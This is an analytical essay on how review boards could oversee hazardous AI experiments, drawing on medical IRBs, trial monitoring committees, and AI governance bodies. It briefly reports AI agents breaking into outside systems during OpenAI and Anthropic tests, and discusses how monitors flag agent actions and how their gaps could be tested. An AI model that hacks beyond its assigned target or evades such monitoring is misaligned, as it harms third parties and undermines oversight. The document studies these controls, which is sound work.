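Whitney and Schneider's own figure is 6,538, presumably because they didn't round the inputs. Hunter points out that the same formula gives 2,087 deaths for a wait of 77 days.

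Hunter's most damaging objection is that hardly any of the eight months was spent on a board's deliberations. The delay came from asking patients for proper consent, which a decent researcher would do without a board. Whether the American form was too long is debatable, but that is also a question about consent rather than board review.

ISIS-2 was also unusually successful. Most trials don't find a treatment that saves thousands of lives, and delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider acknowledge that ISIS-2 was a rare case and say a complete analysis would also count the lives that regulation saves. They cite an Australian estimate that doesn't rely on a single trial. Cancer survival in Australia was improving by about 360 lives a year, so a two-month delay would lead to about 60 more deaths a year. But this assumes that all the improvement came from research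 that Australian committees delayed, and much of it probably came from research abroad.

Hunter also argues that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research barely falls. But that work offsets the delay only if it is about as valuable as the delayed research. For example, a team that spends two months drafting a grant proposal hasn't made up for a late result on heart attacks.

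A weaker version of the argument therefore still holds. Review must cause some deaths when it delays a valuable study for no good reason, but nobody has a credible total. Whitney has applied the same reasoning to SUPPORT, a trial involving newborn babies. He points out that during the years of delay, doctors knew less about how to save such babies from respiratory failure, blindness and death.

### What the delay buys

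Abbott and Grady's *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011) found 43 studies of American institutional review boards (IRBs). Most described how boards work and how much they vary, and none showed how well they protect participants. In 2023 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the two federal agencies responsible for IRBs still hadn't assessed this. The agencies check only whether boards follow the rules, partly because nobody has a validated measure of protection and partly because boards are only one of several things that keep participants safe.

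Whitney called review "a largely data-free zone." He told the blog Astral Codex Ten that no national database lists the studies that boards have refused as abusive, and that he knows of no board that keeps track of them.

That should make people cautious about claims on both sides. The blog's review of Whitney's book *From Oversight to Overkill* summarizes him as arguing that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. The first number can only be a guess if nobody records what boards prevent. It also leaves out nonfatal harms, such as injuries or leaked diagnoses.

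The lack of evidence that review works doesn't show that it fails. A board may do most of its good before it receives an application, because researchers who expect questions about consent design their studies with consent in mind. One medical scientist who commented on the blog sends a project to a board about once a month and has never had one refused or substantially changed. The scientist thought this might be because the team always considers consent at the design stage. But a useless board that approved everything would produce the same record. Telling the two apart would require knowing what researchers would propose if they expected no review.

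Review has some visible benefits, though they are small. Hunter cites an analysis of ethics committees' decision letters, which found that most of the harms the committees tried to prevent were relatively minor. People who take online surveys for a few cents each say that Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the site that hosted the work, wouldn't step in when a researcher unfairly refused to pay them, but that a message to the researcher's IRB often settled the dispute. The Zurich committee recognized the main problems with the Reddit experiment a year before it became a scandal, though it couldn't make anyone act on them.

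Slow approval also doesn't guarantee careful review or attention later. Another commenter, a clinical researcher, described a hospital whose board took six months longer than most other sites to approve a study of a drug that might damage the liver. The doctor in charge there then left patients' liver tests unread for months while they kept taking the drug. When the hospital reported this, the board only acknowledged the report. The story is anonymous and secondhand, but it fits what federal inspectors were finding around 2000. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) quotes their conclusion that boards had to review "too much, too quickly, with too little expertise," and adds that checks on running studies were often perfunctory.

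### Ways to make review faster

Exempting low-risk research from review is a good way to avoid delay if researchers can actually use the exemption. An exemption saves little time if an office has to confirm it and has no reason to hurry. IFP describes a rare-disease study that took two and a half years to approve, although it used only existing tissue samples and would normally qualify for exemption or expedited review. The university made the researchers work through an employee who wrote applications on their behalf, and the first draft took six months. Green's study had a similar problem because most boards did not use the shorter route available to them.

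Using one board for many sites has the best evidence behind it, although that evidence is modest. Since 2018, NIH has required this for the multi-site studies it funds, and the Common Rule followed in 2020. IFP reports that in INVESTED, a trial of flu vaccines for heart patients, sites that gave up their own review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days otherwise. But they also reported higher costs and more paperwork at first, and some still carried out parts of their own review. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research*, from 2026, concludes that there still isn't enough data to say whether single boards are better or more efficient than local ones.

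Commercial boards charge a fee per study and compete partly on speed. Their share of research on new drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to IFP. When IFP described the rare-disease study to one of them, the board estimated that review would take about seven days and cost $1,105. This was only an estimate for a hypothetical customer, but the gap between a week and two and a half years is too large for salesmanship to explain. The clinical researcher on Astral Codex Ten thought competition explained much of the difference, because a clinic can switch boards if one is slow. A clinic could also switch for a worse reason, to avoid a strict board.

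The Covid pandemic showed that review can go very fast when everyone wants it to. RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid treatments, enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after its researchers drafted the protocol. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. If the trial had started 77 days later, many hospitals would have gone through the first wave without knowing this. But reviewers worked this fast partly by putting Covid studies ahead of others. A board reviewing AI research can't put every experiment first, and most AI companies will think their own are urgent.

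Governments can also set deadlines, but their effect depends on what happens when the time runs out. In the United States, a company can start a trial of a new drug 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency objects, though it still needs an IRB's approval. Reviewers can overrun China's 30-day limit and the 90-day target in the 2026 biology policy. For a hazardous AI experiment, approval by default would be reckless, since a company could submit a long, technical plan and wait for the board to run out of time, but refusal by default would let an understaffed board block work by doing nothing. A sensible compromise might be to let low-risk experiments go ahead when the deadline passes and send the others to a named official, who would have to explain any further delay publicly.

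Language models could help with the paperwork. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, blame much of the delay on incomplete applications, slow replies from researchers, and boards that can't search their own past decisions. They propose a model adapted to each board, with access to its policies and earlier rulings. The model would check each application for gaps and contradictions before people saw it, and people would still make the decisions. In an early test they describe, four general-purpose models each found several ethical problems in seven case studies but missed some important ones. Those models are well behind current ones, so the test is weak evidence of what a model would miss today.

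The larger risk, which also worries Porsdam Mann and colleagues, is that members stop thinking hard about a study because a model has already checked it. A model that learns from a board's past rulings would also learn its bad habits, such as fussing over consent forms. AI research also creates a conflict of interest, because the best model for the job might come from the company under review. It would be safer for the board to use another developer's model and limit it to factual checks, such as whether the plan names someone who can stop the run.

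### What a 90-day wait means in AI

METR measures AI progress partly by the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 110 days on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, the best models at the end of a 90-day review could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best models could at the start.

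| Length of review | Example | Growth in task length during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Average in Patel and colleagues' study | 1.1 times |
| 30 days | Normal limit for a Chinese committee | 1.2 times |
| 77 days | Average in New South Wales, 2012 | 1.6 times |
| 90 days | Target in the 2026 biology policy | 1.8 times |
| 286 days | Median in Green and colleagues' study | 6 times |
| 365 days | Longest gap between an IRB's checks on a running study | 10 times |

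The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would put growth over 90 days at a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9. The task lengths were much less certain.

It is less certain that these tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecast length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI saw and 41 times what Google saw. OpenAI's internal figure also grew more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026. If Naam is right, the table exaggerates how much changes during a review. But a model doesn't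 need to be good at messy office work to break into a server, and hacking tests are closer to METR's tasks than most office work is.

The plan for an experiment can go out of date while it waits for approval. By the time a board approves a hacking test for one model, the company may have a stronger model that it would rather test. The company would then have to go back to the board, or run the new model under the old approval and hope that the isolation is strong enough for it.

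Whether a delay makes people safer depends on what else is delayed. If a board takes 90 days to approve a dangerous-capability evaluation, and the company's staff use the model for their daily work in the meantime, they do so without knowing whether it has dangerous capabilities. Whitney and Schneider's argument is strong here because the delayed research would protect people. The obvious fix is to hold back the model until the evaluation is done, which would also give the company a reason to send the board a clear plan.

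Delaying an experiment meant to make models more capable might itself be a benefit, because it gives people more time to prepare safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a coordinated slowdown at the frontier. But if only one company has to wait, its rivals may get ahead, so the benefit would depend on the others waiting too.

### More experiments than anyone can read

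A review board could keep up with AI research if companies ran only a few experiments a month. Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026 to show the public how much of this work AI now does. By August, Claude models were leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that they did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. The figure had been below 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements. No task that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

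The 26% figure is a rough estimate. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, one Claude model investigated how much AI contributed to them, and another graded the results. A model could easily misjudge that contribution. But even if the true figure is half as large, the increase since February is still very large.

Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Reading one every second without a break would take more than 30 years. Nearly all of them are presumably harmless, such as opening a file, and no sensible board would want to see those. But a board can't tell in advance which few matter.

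### Approving classes of experiment in advance

One way to reduce delay is for a board to approve a class of experiments once and let the company run as many as it likes within set limits. For example, a company might ask for permission to run hacking tests on networks with no route to the internet. The board would spend several weeks reviewing the request. It might agree on condition that someone tests the isolation before each run, software monitors the agents' reasoning, and a named person on call can stop the run at any hour. Each test that met these conditions could then start immediately. A test that needed an internet connection would require a separate review.

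Reviewing one set of conditions for thousands of runs spreads the delay across them, so a 30-day review becomes tolerable. It also suits committees, because members with limited time could think carefully about a single set of conditions but would only skim a thousand plans.

The approval would need to expire, and it would make more sense to tie its expiry to capability than to a fixed date. At METR's rate, a one-year approval would end up covering models that can handle tasks ten times as long as those the board had in mind. A capability-based approval would lapse when a new model's task length is double that of the model the board considered. On the current trend, the company would have to return about every three or four months, or sooner after a sudden jump in capability and later if progress slowed.

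The weak point of approving a class of runs is that somebody still has to decide whether each run belongs to it. Anthropic would have made an honest mistake by putting its supposedly offline tests in the approved class. A quick attempt to reach an outside website from inside the network would have caught it. Where possible, a machine should be able to check the conditions before the run starts, and people should inspect a random sample. There will also be pressure to make classes as broad as possible, but approving a class as broad as "cybersecurity research" would mean very little.

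### Watching experiments while they run

Approval in advance can't deal with surprises, and in OpenAI's failed test the serious mistakes came after the start. The data monitoring committees that oversee many large clinical trials are a useful model for handling this. Each is a small group, usually doctors and at least one statistician, with no stake in the result. Before the trial starts, the committee and the researchers agree on limits, such as how large a difference in deaths would justify stopping. The committee then checks at set intervals how patients are doing on each treatment, which the researchers usually aren't allowed to see. It recommends that the trial continue, change or stop, and whoever runs the trial normally makes the final decision.

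These committees do stop trials. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative's monitoring committee recommended ending a trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 American women about three years early, because breast cancers had passed the limit agreed in advance. An IRB that approved the plan in the 1990s couldn't have foreseen this, and a yearly paperwork check might well have missed it.

An AI version would borrow the limits agreed in advance and the people with no stake in the result. The limits would be simpler than in medicine. A statistician needs many cases to tell whether a drug causes cancer, but one agent attacking a computer outside its assigned target is enough to justify a halt. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from September 2026, similarly recommends monitoring high-stakes AI research experiments and having a way to shut them down. OpenAI's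 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is one of its many authors, so the idea has some support inside the companies.

A trial's committee may meet every few months, but AI agents can do serious damage within hours, as OpenAI's did. Software would have to monitor each run and pause it, or page someone who can, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule now requires for the most severe alerts. The committee would set the limits beforehand, investigate each pause, and decide whether the run may restart. The restart decision can usually wait a day or two, and it is the one OpenAI got most badly wrong in July.

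Anthropic already has much of the software. According to IT之家, one system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system scans records of finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, but only about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. This is probably the only practical way to handle so many records, but it means that software selects what people see. The number of blocked actions also doesn't show how many dangerous ones got through, just as an IRB's list of requested changes doesn't show how many harms it missed.

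An outside committee could test this with fairly little effort by planting fake break-ins among the agents' records and counting how many reach a person. It could also read a few hundred of the flagged transcripts that go unread each week. If either exercise turned up a real attack on somebody's server, the company would have a good reason to stop its riskiest runs until it had fixed the monitor.

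## Who should appoint and pay the reviewers?

A company that wants to run a hazardous AI experiment shouldn't choose its reviewers or decide whether they keep their jobs, even if it pays for the review. An in-house board understands the work, but its members answer to the employer whose project they might have to refuse. An outside board that depends on fees can lose a client by rejecting a project. A government board doesn't need the company's money, but politicians can pressure it, and it may never see an unreleased model.

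Medicine has tried versions of all three: in-house boards at American universities, publicly appointed committees in Britain, and commercial boards. The commercial boards offer the best evidence of what happens when applicants pay for the review.

### Boards that live on fees

According to Ropes & Gray's *The US Government Accountability Office Recommends Actions to Improve Federal Oversight* (2023), commercial boards, also called independent IRBs, made up only 2% of American IRBs in 2021 but reviewed nearly half of the research on new drugs. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of that half, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), or about 44% of all the new-drug research in the data. Both grew by buying smaller boards with money from private equity firms, which buy businesses to sell them later at a profit. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figures,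 because universities and hospitals were running fewer trials.

Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that the pursuit of profit or speed could distract these boards from possible harm to participants. Some of the companies also sell advice on how to design a trial, so one part of a business may review what another part helped to write. To limit these conflicts, some boards ban members from owning shares in the company, keep sales staff out of meetings, and don't let investors see the studies. Federal rules don't require any of this, because they cover only the conflicts of individual members. There is little evidence that these precautions lead to better decisions.

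In-house boards have conflicts of interest too. GAO cites a 2015 survey of IRB members at academic institutions. Among those who reported a conflict, 25% had voted on a study in which they had one.

### The fake study of 2009

Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress how GAO's undercover investigators had tested independent review boards. The investigators invented a medical device company with only a mailbox for an address. Its fictional product, a device to help women heal after surgery, resembled products that the Food and Drug Administration considers a significant risk. They forged a researcher's résumé and medical license, then sent their study plan to three boards.

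One of them, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The board believed a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device, though it could have checked the claim in a public database. It asked for a consent form that a fifth grader could read, but not for the animal studies that the plan mentioned.

The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three boards questioned the forged credentials.

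The investigators also invented an IRB, advertised "Fast Approval!" and registered it with the health department through an online form. A real company then sent them a study involving invasive surgery, which the fake board could have approved. Five other companies asked about its services.

This is strong evidence against Coast but weak evidence against commercial boards in general. The investigators picked three boards that required little paperwork, and two of them did well. They didn't test any in-house boards, so nobody knows whether those would have done better. A university board would, however, have noticed that the researcher didn't work at the university.

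Coast complained that GAO had committed fraud, and said no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm, according to BioWorld. Bart Stupak, a congressman, accused Coast of putting its finances ahead of patients. In April 2009 Coast announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Its carelessness eventually ruined it, but only because GAO ran a sting, and major drug companies had been happy to use it until then.

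### Are outside boards freer of local pressure?

IFP argues that they are, and its main example is Jesse Gelsinger's death in a gene therapy trial in 1999. The lead researcher, James Wilson, had a large financial interest in a company that stood to gain from the trial. His university had waived parts of its conflict-of-interest policy, licensed technology to the company and come to depend on it for research money. Most of the people overseeing the trial were the university's own faculty.

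The board was very poorly placed to refuse the study, and an outside board would have been freer to do so. But some of the failures came later, when researchers departed from the plan and didn't properly report patients' bad reactions. A distant board could easily have missed those. In GAO's small sample, four of the five in-house boards routinely visited research sites, or had colleagues do so, compared with two of the six independent boards.

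A fee-charging board for frontier AI would also depend more on each client than a medical board does. WCG has many drug companies as clients, so it can risk annoying one. A board with six AI companies as clients could lose a sixth or more of its income if its refusals drove one away.

In *Institutional Review Board Quality, Private Equity, and Promoting Ethical Human Subjects Research*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2020) suggest independent nonprofit boards to keep the efficiency of commercial review with fewer conflicts of interest. Such boards would have no investors, but any that were funded by fees would still need clients.

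### Boards that a company can ignore or close

AI companies have mostly set up advisory bodies and chosen the members themselves. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on the ethics of AI and other advanced technology. Many people objected to two of its members: Kay Coles James, president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, head of a drone company. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it. A board can't effectively refuse anything if its sponsor can abolish it that quickly.

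Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for AI and policing technology. In June 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned.

Resigning was probably the strongest action the members could take, and it showed the public that something was wrong. But each member can resign only once, and the company then has fewer critics inside. Members also can't resign over an experiment they never hear about, so the threat of resignation is weaker when a company can keep its plans secret.

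### Boards with legal power

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is harder to ignore, because its members sit on the board of the nonprofit behind the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That authority applies to releases, but the prototype in the July 2026 incident was never meant for release.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined the nonprofit's board and this committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave a roughly 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it a lot if it rose to the occasion,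 and that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing its safety practices by joining.

It is encouraging that OpenAI's board accepted someone who says this in public. He also has technical knowledge that most board members lack. But he is only one member, and he asked outsiders to judge AI companies by behavior and results they can verify. That is a sensible standard for the committee too.

A board can also use its legal power and still be overruled in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. After an outcry inside and outside the company, Altman returned and some of the directors had to resign. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't enforce the decision when the staff opposed it. A committee that halted an important experiment might face a similar revolt.

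Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts indirectly, through a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors it controls this way has grown over time. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the trust elects a majority of the board, and that trustees may not directly hold company stock. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters.

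Trustees without shares have less reason than most directors to care about the share price, which is a clear advantage. But they only choose the directors, who oversee the managers running the experiments. They could replace directors who tolerated reckless tests, but that might take several months, so they couldn't stop a test that was already going wrong.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

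1. Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release, and keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

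Including training improves on safety frameworks that apply mainly at release. But none of the layers gives anyone the job of approving a hazardous experiment before it starts. If the auditor finds that the controls are poor, the company's own directors decide what to do about it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

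The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

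| Body | Who chooses the members | Who can remove them or end the body | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | Google | Google | Nothing |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Axon | Nothing |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | Can delay a release, as OpenAI described it in 2024 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic at first, then the trustees | Its powers have no end date, but can be amended | Its choice of directors |
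| Auditor under the White House Accord | The company | The company | Nothing in the accord |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who may do the independent assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest, so one company could hire a demanding auditor and another an easy one. An auditor might even assess controls it had helped design, much like the medical review companies that also advise on trials. The gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications.

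In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest pairing accounting firms, which know how to audit an organization, with specialist evaluators, who know more about AI models. In the least demanding version of the review they describe, the company delays nothing, whatever the reviewers find. In the most demanding version, it holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas. Even then, the reviewers would check only whether the company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

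### A government reviewer

The US government already has a small group in the Commerce Department that assesses new AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its recent history shows that a public body isn't automatically independent. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A month later PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had been told to answer informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

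Closer ties to the White House could make the center more effective, and a White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems. But the president had just praised AI companies for policing themselves, and a tester who found otherwise would be contradicting him. Britain's medical research committees are better protected from such pressure, because the authority that appoints them isn't promoting the studies they review.

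A government does have one advantage that no contractor has. It can pass a law that forces a company to open its doors.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies offered to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. An evaluator embedded in a company could look at a test that started that morning and ask the engineer at the next desk about it. By contrast, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the outsiders who investigated OpenAI's July incident had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

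Goyal and colleagues also tried to measure how much access matters, using simulated audits that varied how far the auditor could see inside a model, how many questions it could ask and how much computing power it had. Extra questions and computing power helped more than seeing inside when the auditor was checking whether a model treated two groups differently. But seeing inside was decisive for catching a developer who passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another.

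Most of the models in these experiments were small, and none of the tests resembled a review of a hacking experiment. The second result still matters because an auditor who relies on material from the company may need deep access just to tell whether that material is genuine.

Embedded evaluators may lose some independence. They would work alongside the people they assess and might want a job at the company one day, and the company could end the arrangement if it disliked their findings. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators who see a lot and many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. A review board could use both, with embedded evaluators reporting to it instead of to the company.

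It is too early to judge what the September offers are worth, but one assessment since then shows how important the right to publish is. In November METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust. METR could still publish an unwelcome conclusion, and it also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

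Anthropic has a respectable reason for redacting, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could make the problem worse. But the company decides what to cut from a report about itself. Before starting, an evaluator could agree with the company on the grounds for redaction and on the evaluator's right to say publicly when a cut weakens the case for its conclusions. A second outsider could read the full version and check whether the cuts were justified. The four layers of the White House Accord don't settle any of this, because auditors report to the company's directors and nobody is required to tell the public.

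### What protects a reviewer who disagrees?

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives the company's and the researchers' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

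The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, including a safety researcher. But OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment, so it has no neutral finding to support its decision, and the researchers had nobody independent to appeal to before losing their jobs.

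An in-house reviewer would be in much the same position as the three, who weren't members of a review board. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A reviewer whose warnings are dismissed has to choose between dropping the matter and taking it to someone outside the company, and going outside now looks riskier.

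Some protections would be fairly easy to adopt. A company could put in writing what its reviewers may tell a named outside evaluator, so that nobody has to guess. It could also give reviewers fixed terms and let someone outside management decide whether to dismiss one early. At OpenAI, that might be the Safety and Security Committee. A company could still sideline a reviewer by giving them less information or leaving them out of meetings, which is harder to prove than a dismissal.

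### Paying reviewers without choosing them

The best protection is probably for reviewers to work for someone other than the organization whose research they review. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions on individual Facebook and Instagram posts, is a partial model. Meta put money into a trust, which funds a separate company that hires the board's members. A member who rules against Meta therefore doesn't have to worry about Meta cutting their pay the next month.

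However, Meta appointed the trustees, and critics have accused the board of avoiding controversial decisions. Taking down a post also costs Meta far less than halting a major experiment would cost an AI company.

Several AI companies could pay into one fund, in proportion to how much computing power they use for research, and a body that none of them controls could assign reviewers to each experiment. No company could then choose a more lenient board or withhold money from one that had rejected its experiment. This would fix the worst flaw of commercial review without taxpayers' money.

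If the companies pay into a shared fund for the reviewers, someone still has to choose the people who run it. If the companies choose them jointly, they may all prefer someone lenient, and if the government does, the appointments may change with each election. Splitting the seats among the government, the companies and scientific bodies would make it harder for any one of them to control the reviewers. The companies would also have to commit to several years of funding at a time, or they could stop paying the first time the reviewers refuse a project.

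## How can a review board itself be held to account?

Outsiders would have to check a review board's decisions, including its refusals, and hardly anyone does this for IRBs. Federal inspectors visit few of them each year and concentrate on whether they follow procedure. A board for AI experiments would need closer checks. An independent board is likely to refuse too many experiments and a company's own board to approve too many, so the checks on each would need to look for that error. No law in force in the United States or the EU at the end of 2026 specifies who must review a company's internal AI experiments.

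### What IRBs don't record

Wrong refusals hardly ever come to light, because nobody can see the results of a study that never took place, whereas a wrong approval is sometimes exposed when a participant gets hurt. Whitney's complaint that no national database lists refused studies is therefore serious. In his comments on Astral Codex Ten, he adds that some boards are proud of rejecting a particular study, but they decide in private, so neither the public nor other boards can judge whether they were right. Other boards pride themselves on improving the science of the studies they review, but Whitney knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its suggestions helped.

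GAO interviewed officials at 11 IRBs for its 2023 report. Nine of the boards collected data on their own performance, but mostly on how many studies they reviewed, how fast, and whether they followed the rules. Three tracked problems such as participants' complaints or unexpected harm, and one surveyed participants about their experience. Officials at one board pointed out that harm during a study may have nothing to do with how well the board reviewed it. That is true of any single case, but a board has to track harm across studies to notice a pattern.

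### What federal inspectors look at

The two federal bodies that inspect IRBs are the Food and Drug Administration and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, the Food and Drug Administration averaged about 133 inspections a year. The Office for Human Research Protections averaged seven, less than 1% of the boards it oversees. Three or four of its roughly 21 staff worked on compliance.

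The smaller office inspects boards more thoroughly when it does visit. Its team of eight to ten people reads the files on 30 to 50 studies and attends one or two board meetings, while the Food and Drug Administration samples up to three studies. This may partly explain why their results differ so much. The Food and Drug Administration found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections. The smaller office found that boards had broken rules in 52% of its routine inspections, but it completed only 29 of those in 12 years, and the two agencies classify violations differently.

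Few boards suffered any consequences. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted the work of eight boards, and the Office for Human Research Protections restricted none. The most common faults in the FDA's warning letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures. Minutes matter because nobody can reconstruct a decision without them, but a board that keeps perfect minutes can still approve a reckless study.

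The agencies also choose which boards to inspect partly based on unreliable figures. One organization with eight boards reported their combined total of reviewed studies for each board, so every board looked about eight times as busy as it was.

GAO recommended that the agencies work out how many inspections they need and find ways to measure whether boards protect people. In May 2026 GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open or partly addressed, although its latest notes on them date from 2024. One clear improvement is that the Food and Drug Administration now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. It had noticed that these boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it picked for inspection.

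Frontier AI would need only a few boards, so an inspector could observe meetings of every board each year. The inspector would still need a way to judge whether the boards' decisions were good.

### Why an independent board may refuse too much

Schneider, the law professor who worked with Whitney on the harm caused by delay, argues that IRBs have more incentive to reject studies than to approve them. "If IRBs say no, little harm can come to them," he told Inside Higher Ed in an interview about his book *The Censor's Hand*. A rejected researcher has good reason not to annoy the board, since it will also judge the next application. If the board approves a study that goes wrong, its institution may face embarrassment, lawsuits and federal sanctions, but nobody sues when a cure is delayed.

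The Common Rule requires boards to give written reasons for a refusal, so Schneider overstates part of his case when he says they needn't explain their decisions. Outright refusals seem to be rare, since only one of the 43 Veterans Affairs sites in Green's study rejected it. Boards instead show their caution by repeatedly asking for changes, which fits Schneider's argument well because another round of revisions is almost no burden to the board.

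He would rather punish researchers who do harm than make everyone ask permission, and he points out that doctors and journalists don't need a board's approval for each treatment or interview question. This is a good argument for low-risk research, but it is much weaker for an AI experiment that could do more damage than the company can pay for, or damage that nobody traces back to the company.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten describes a different remedy, from a Google book on keeping software reliable. Managers set a target for how often a service may crash. If it crashes more often, engineers should slow down, and if it crashes less often, they are being overcautious and should release changes faster. An AI board couldn't accept a quota of break-ins, but it could apply the idea to false alarms. Its limits are probably too loose if none of the pauses it orders proves unnecessary, and too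 tight if nearly all of them do.

### Why a company's own board may approve too much

When a review board inside an AI company refuses to approve research, the company immediately loses time to rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses while the others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, without making the world any safer. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026. Investors who have paid for speed won't welcome delays, and board members who own shares would bear some of the cost themselves.

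A wrong approval may hurt the company much less than a wrong refusal, since the harm can fall on strangers who never find out who caused it. Anthropic took about seven months to notice a break-in by one of its models. A big enough failure does hurt the company, and OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after its own failure. But the pressure to approve is probably stronger, because a scandal is only possible, while a wrong refusal will almost certainly lose the company its lead.

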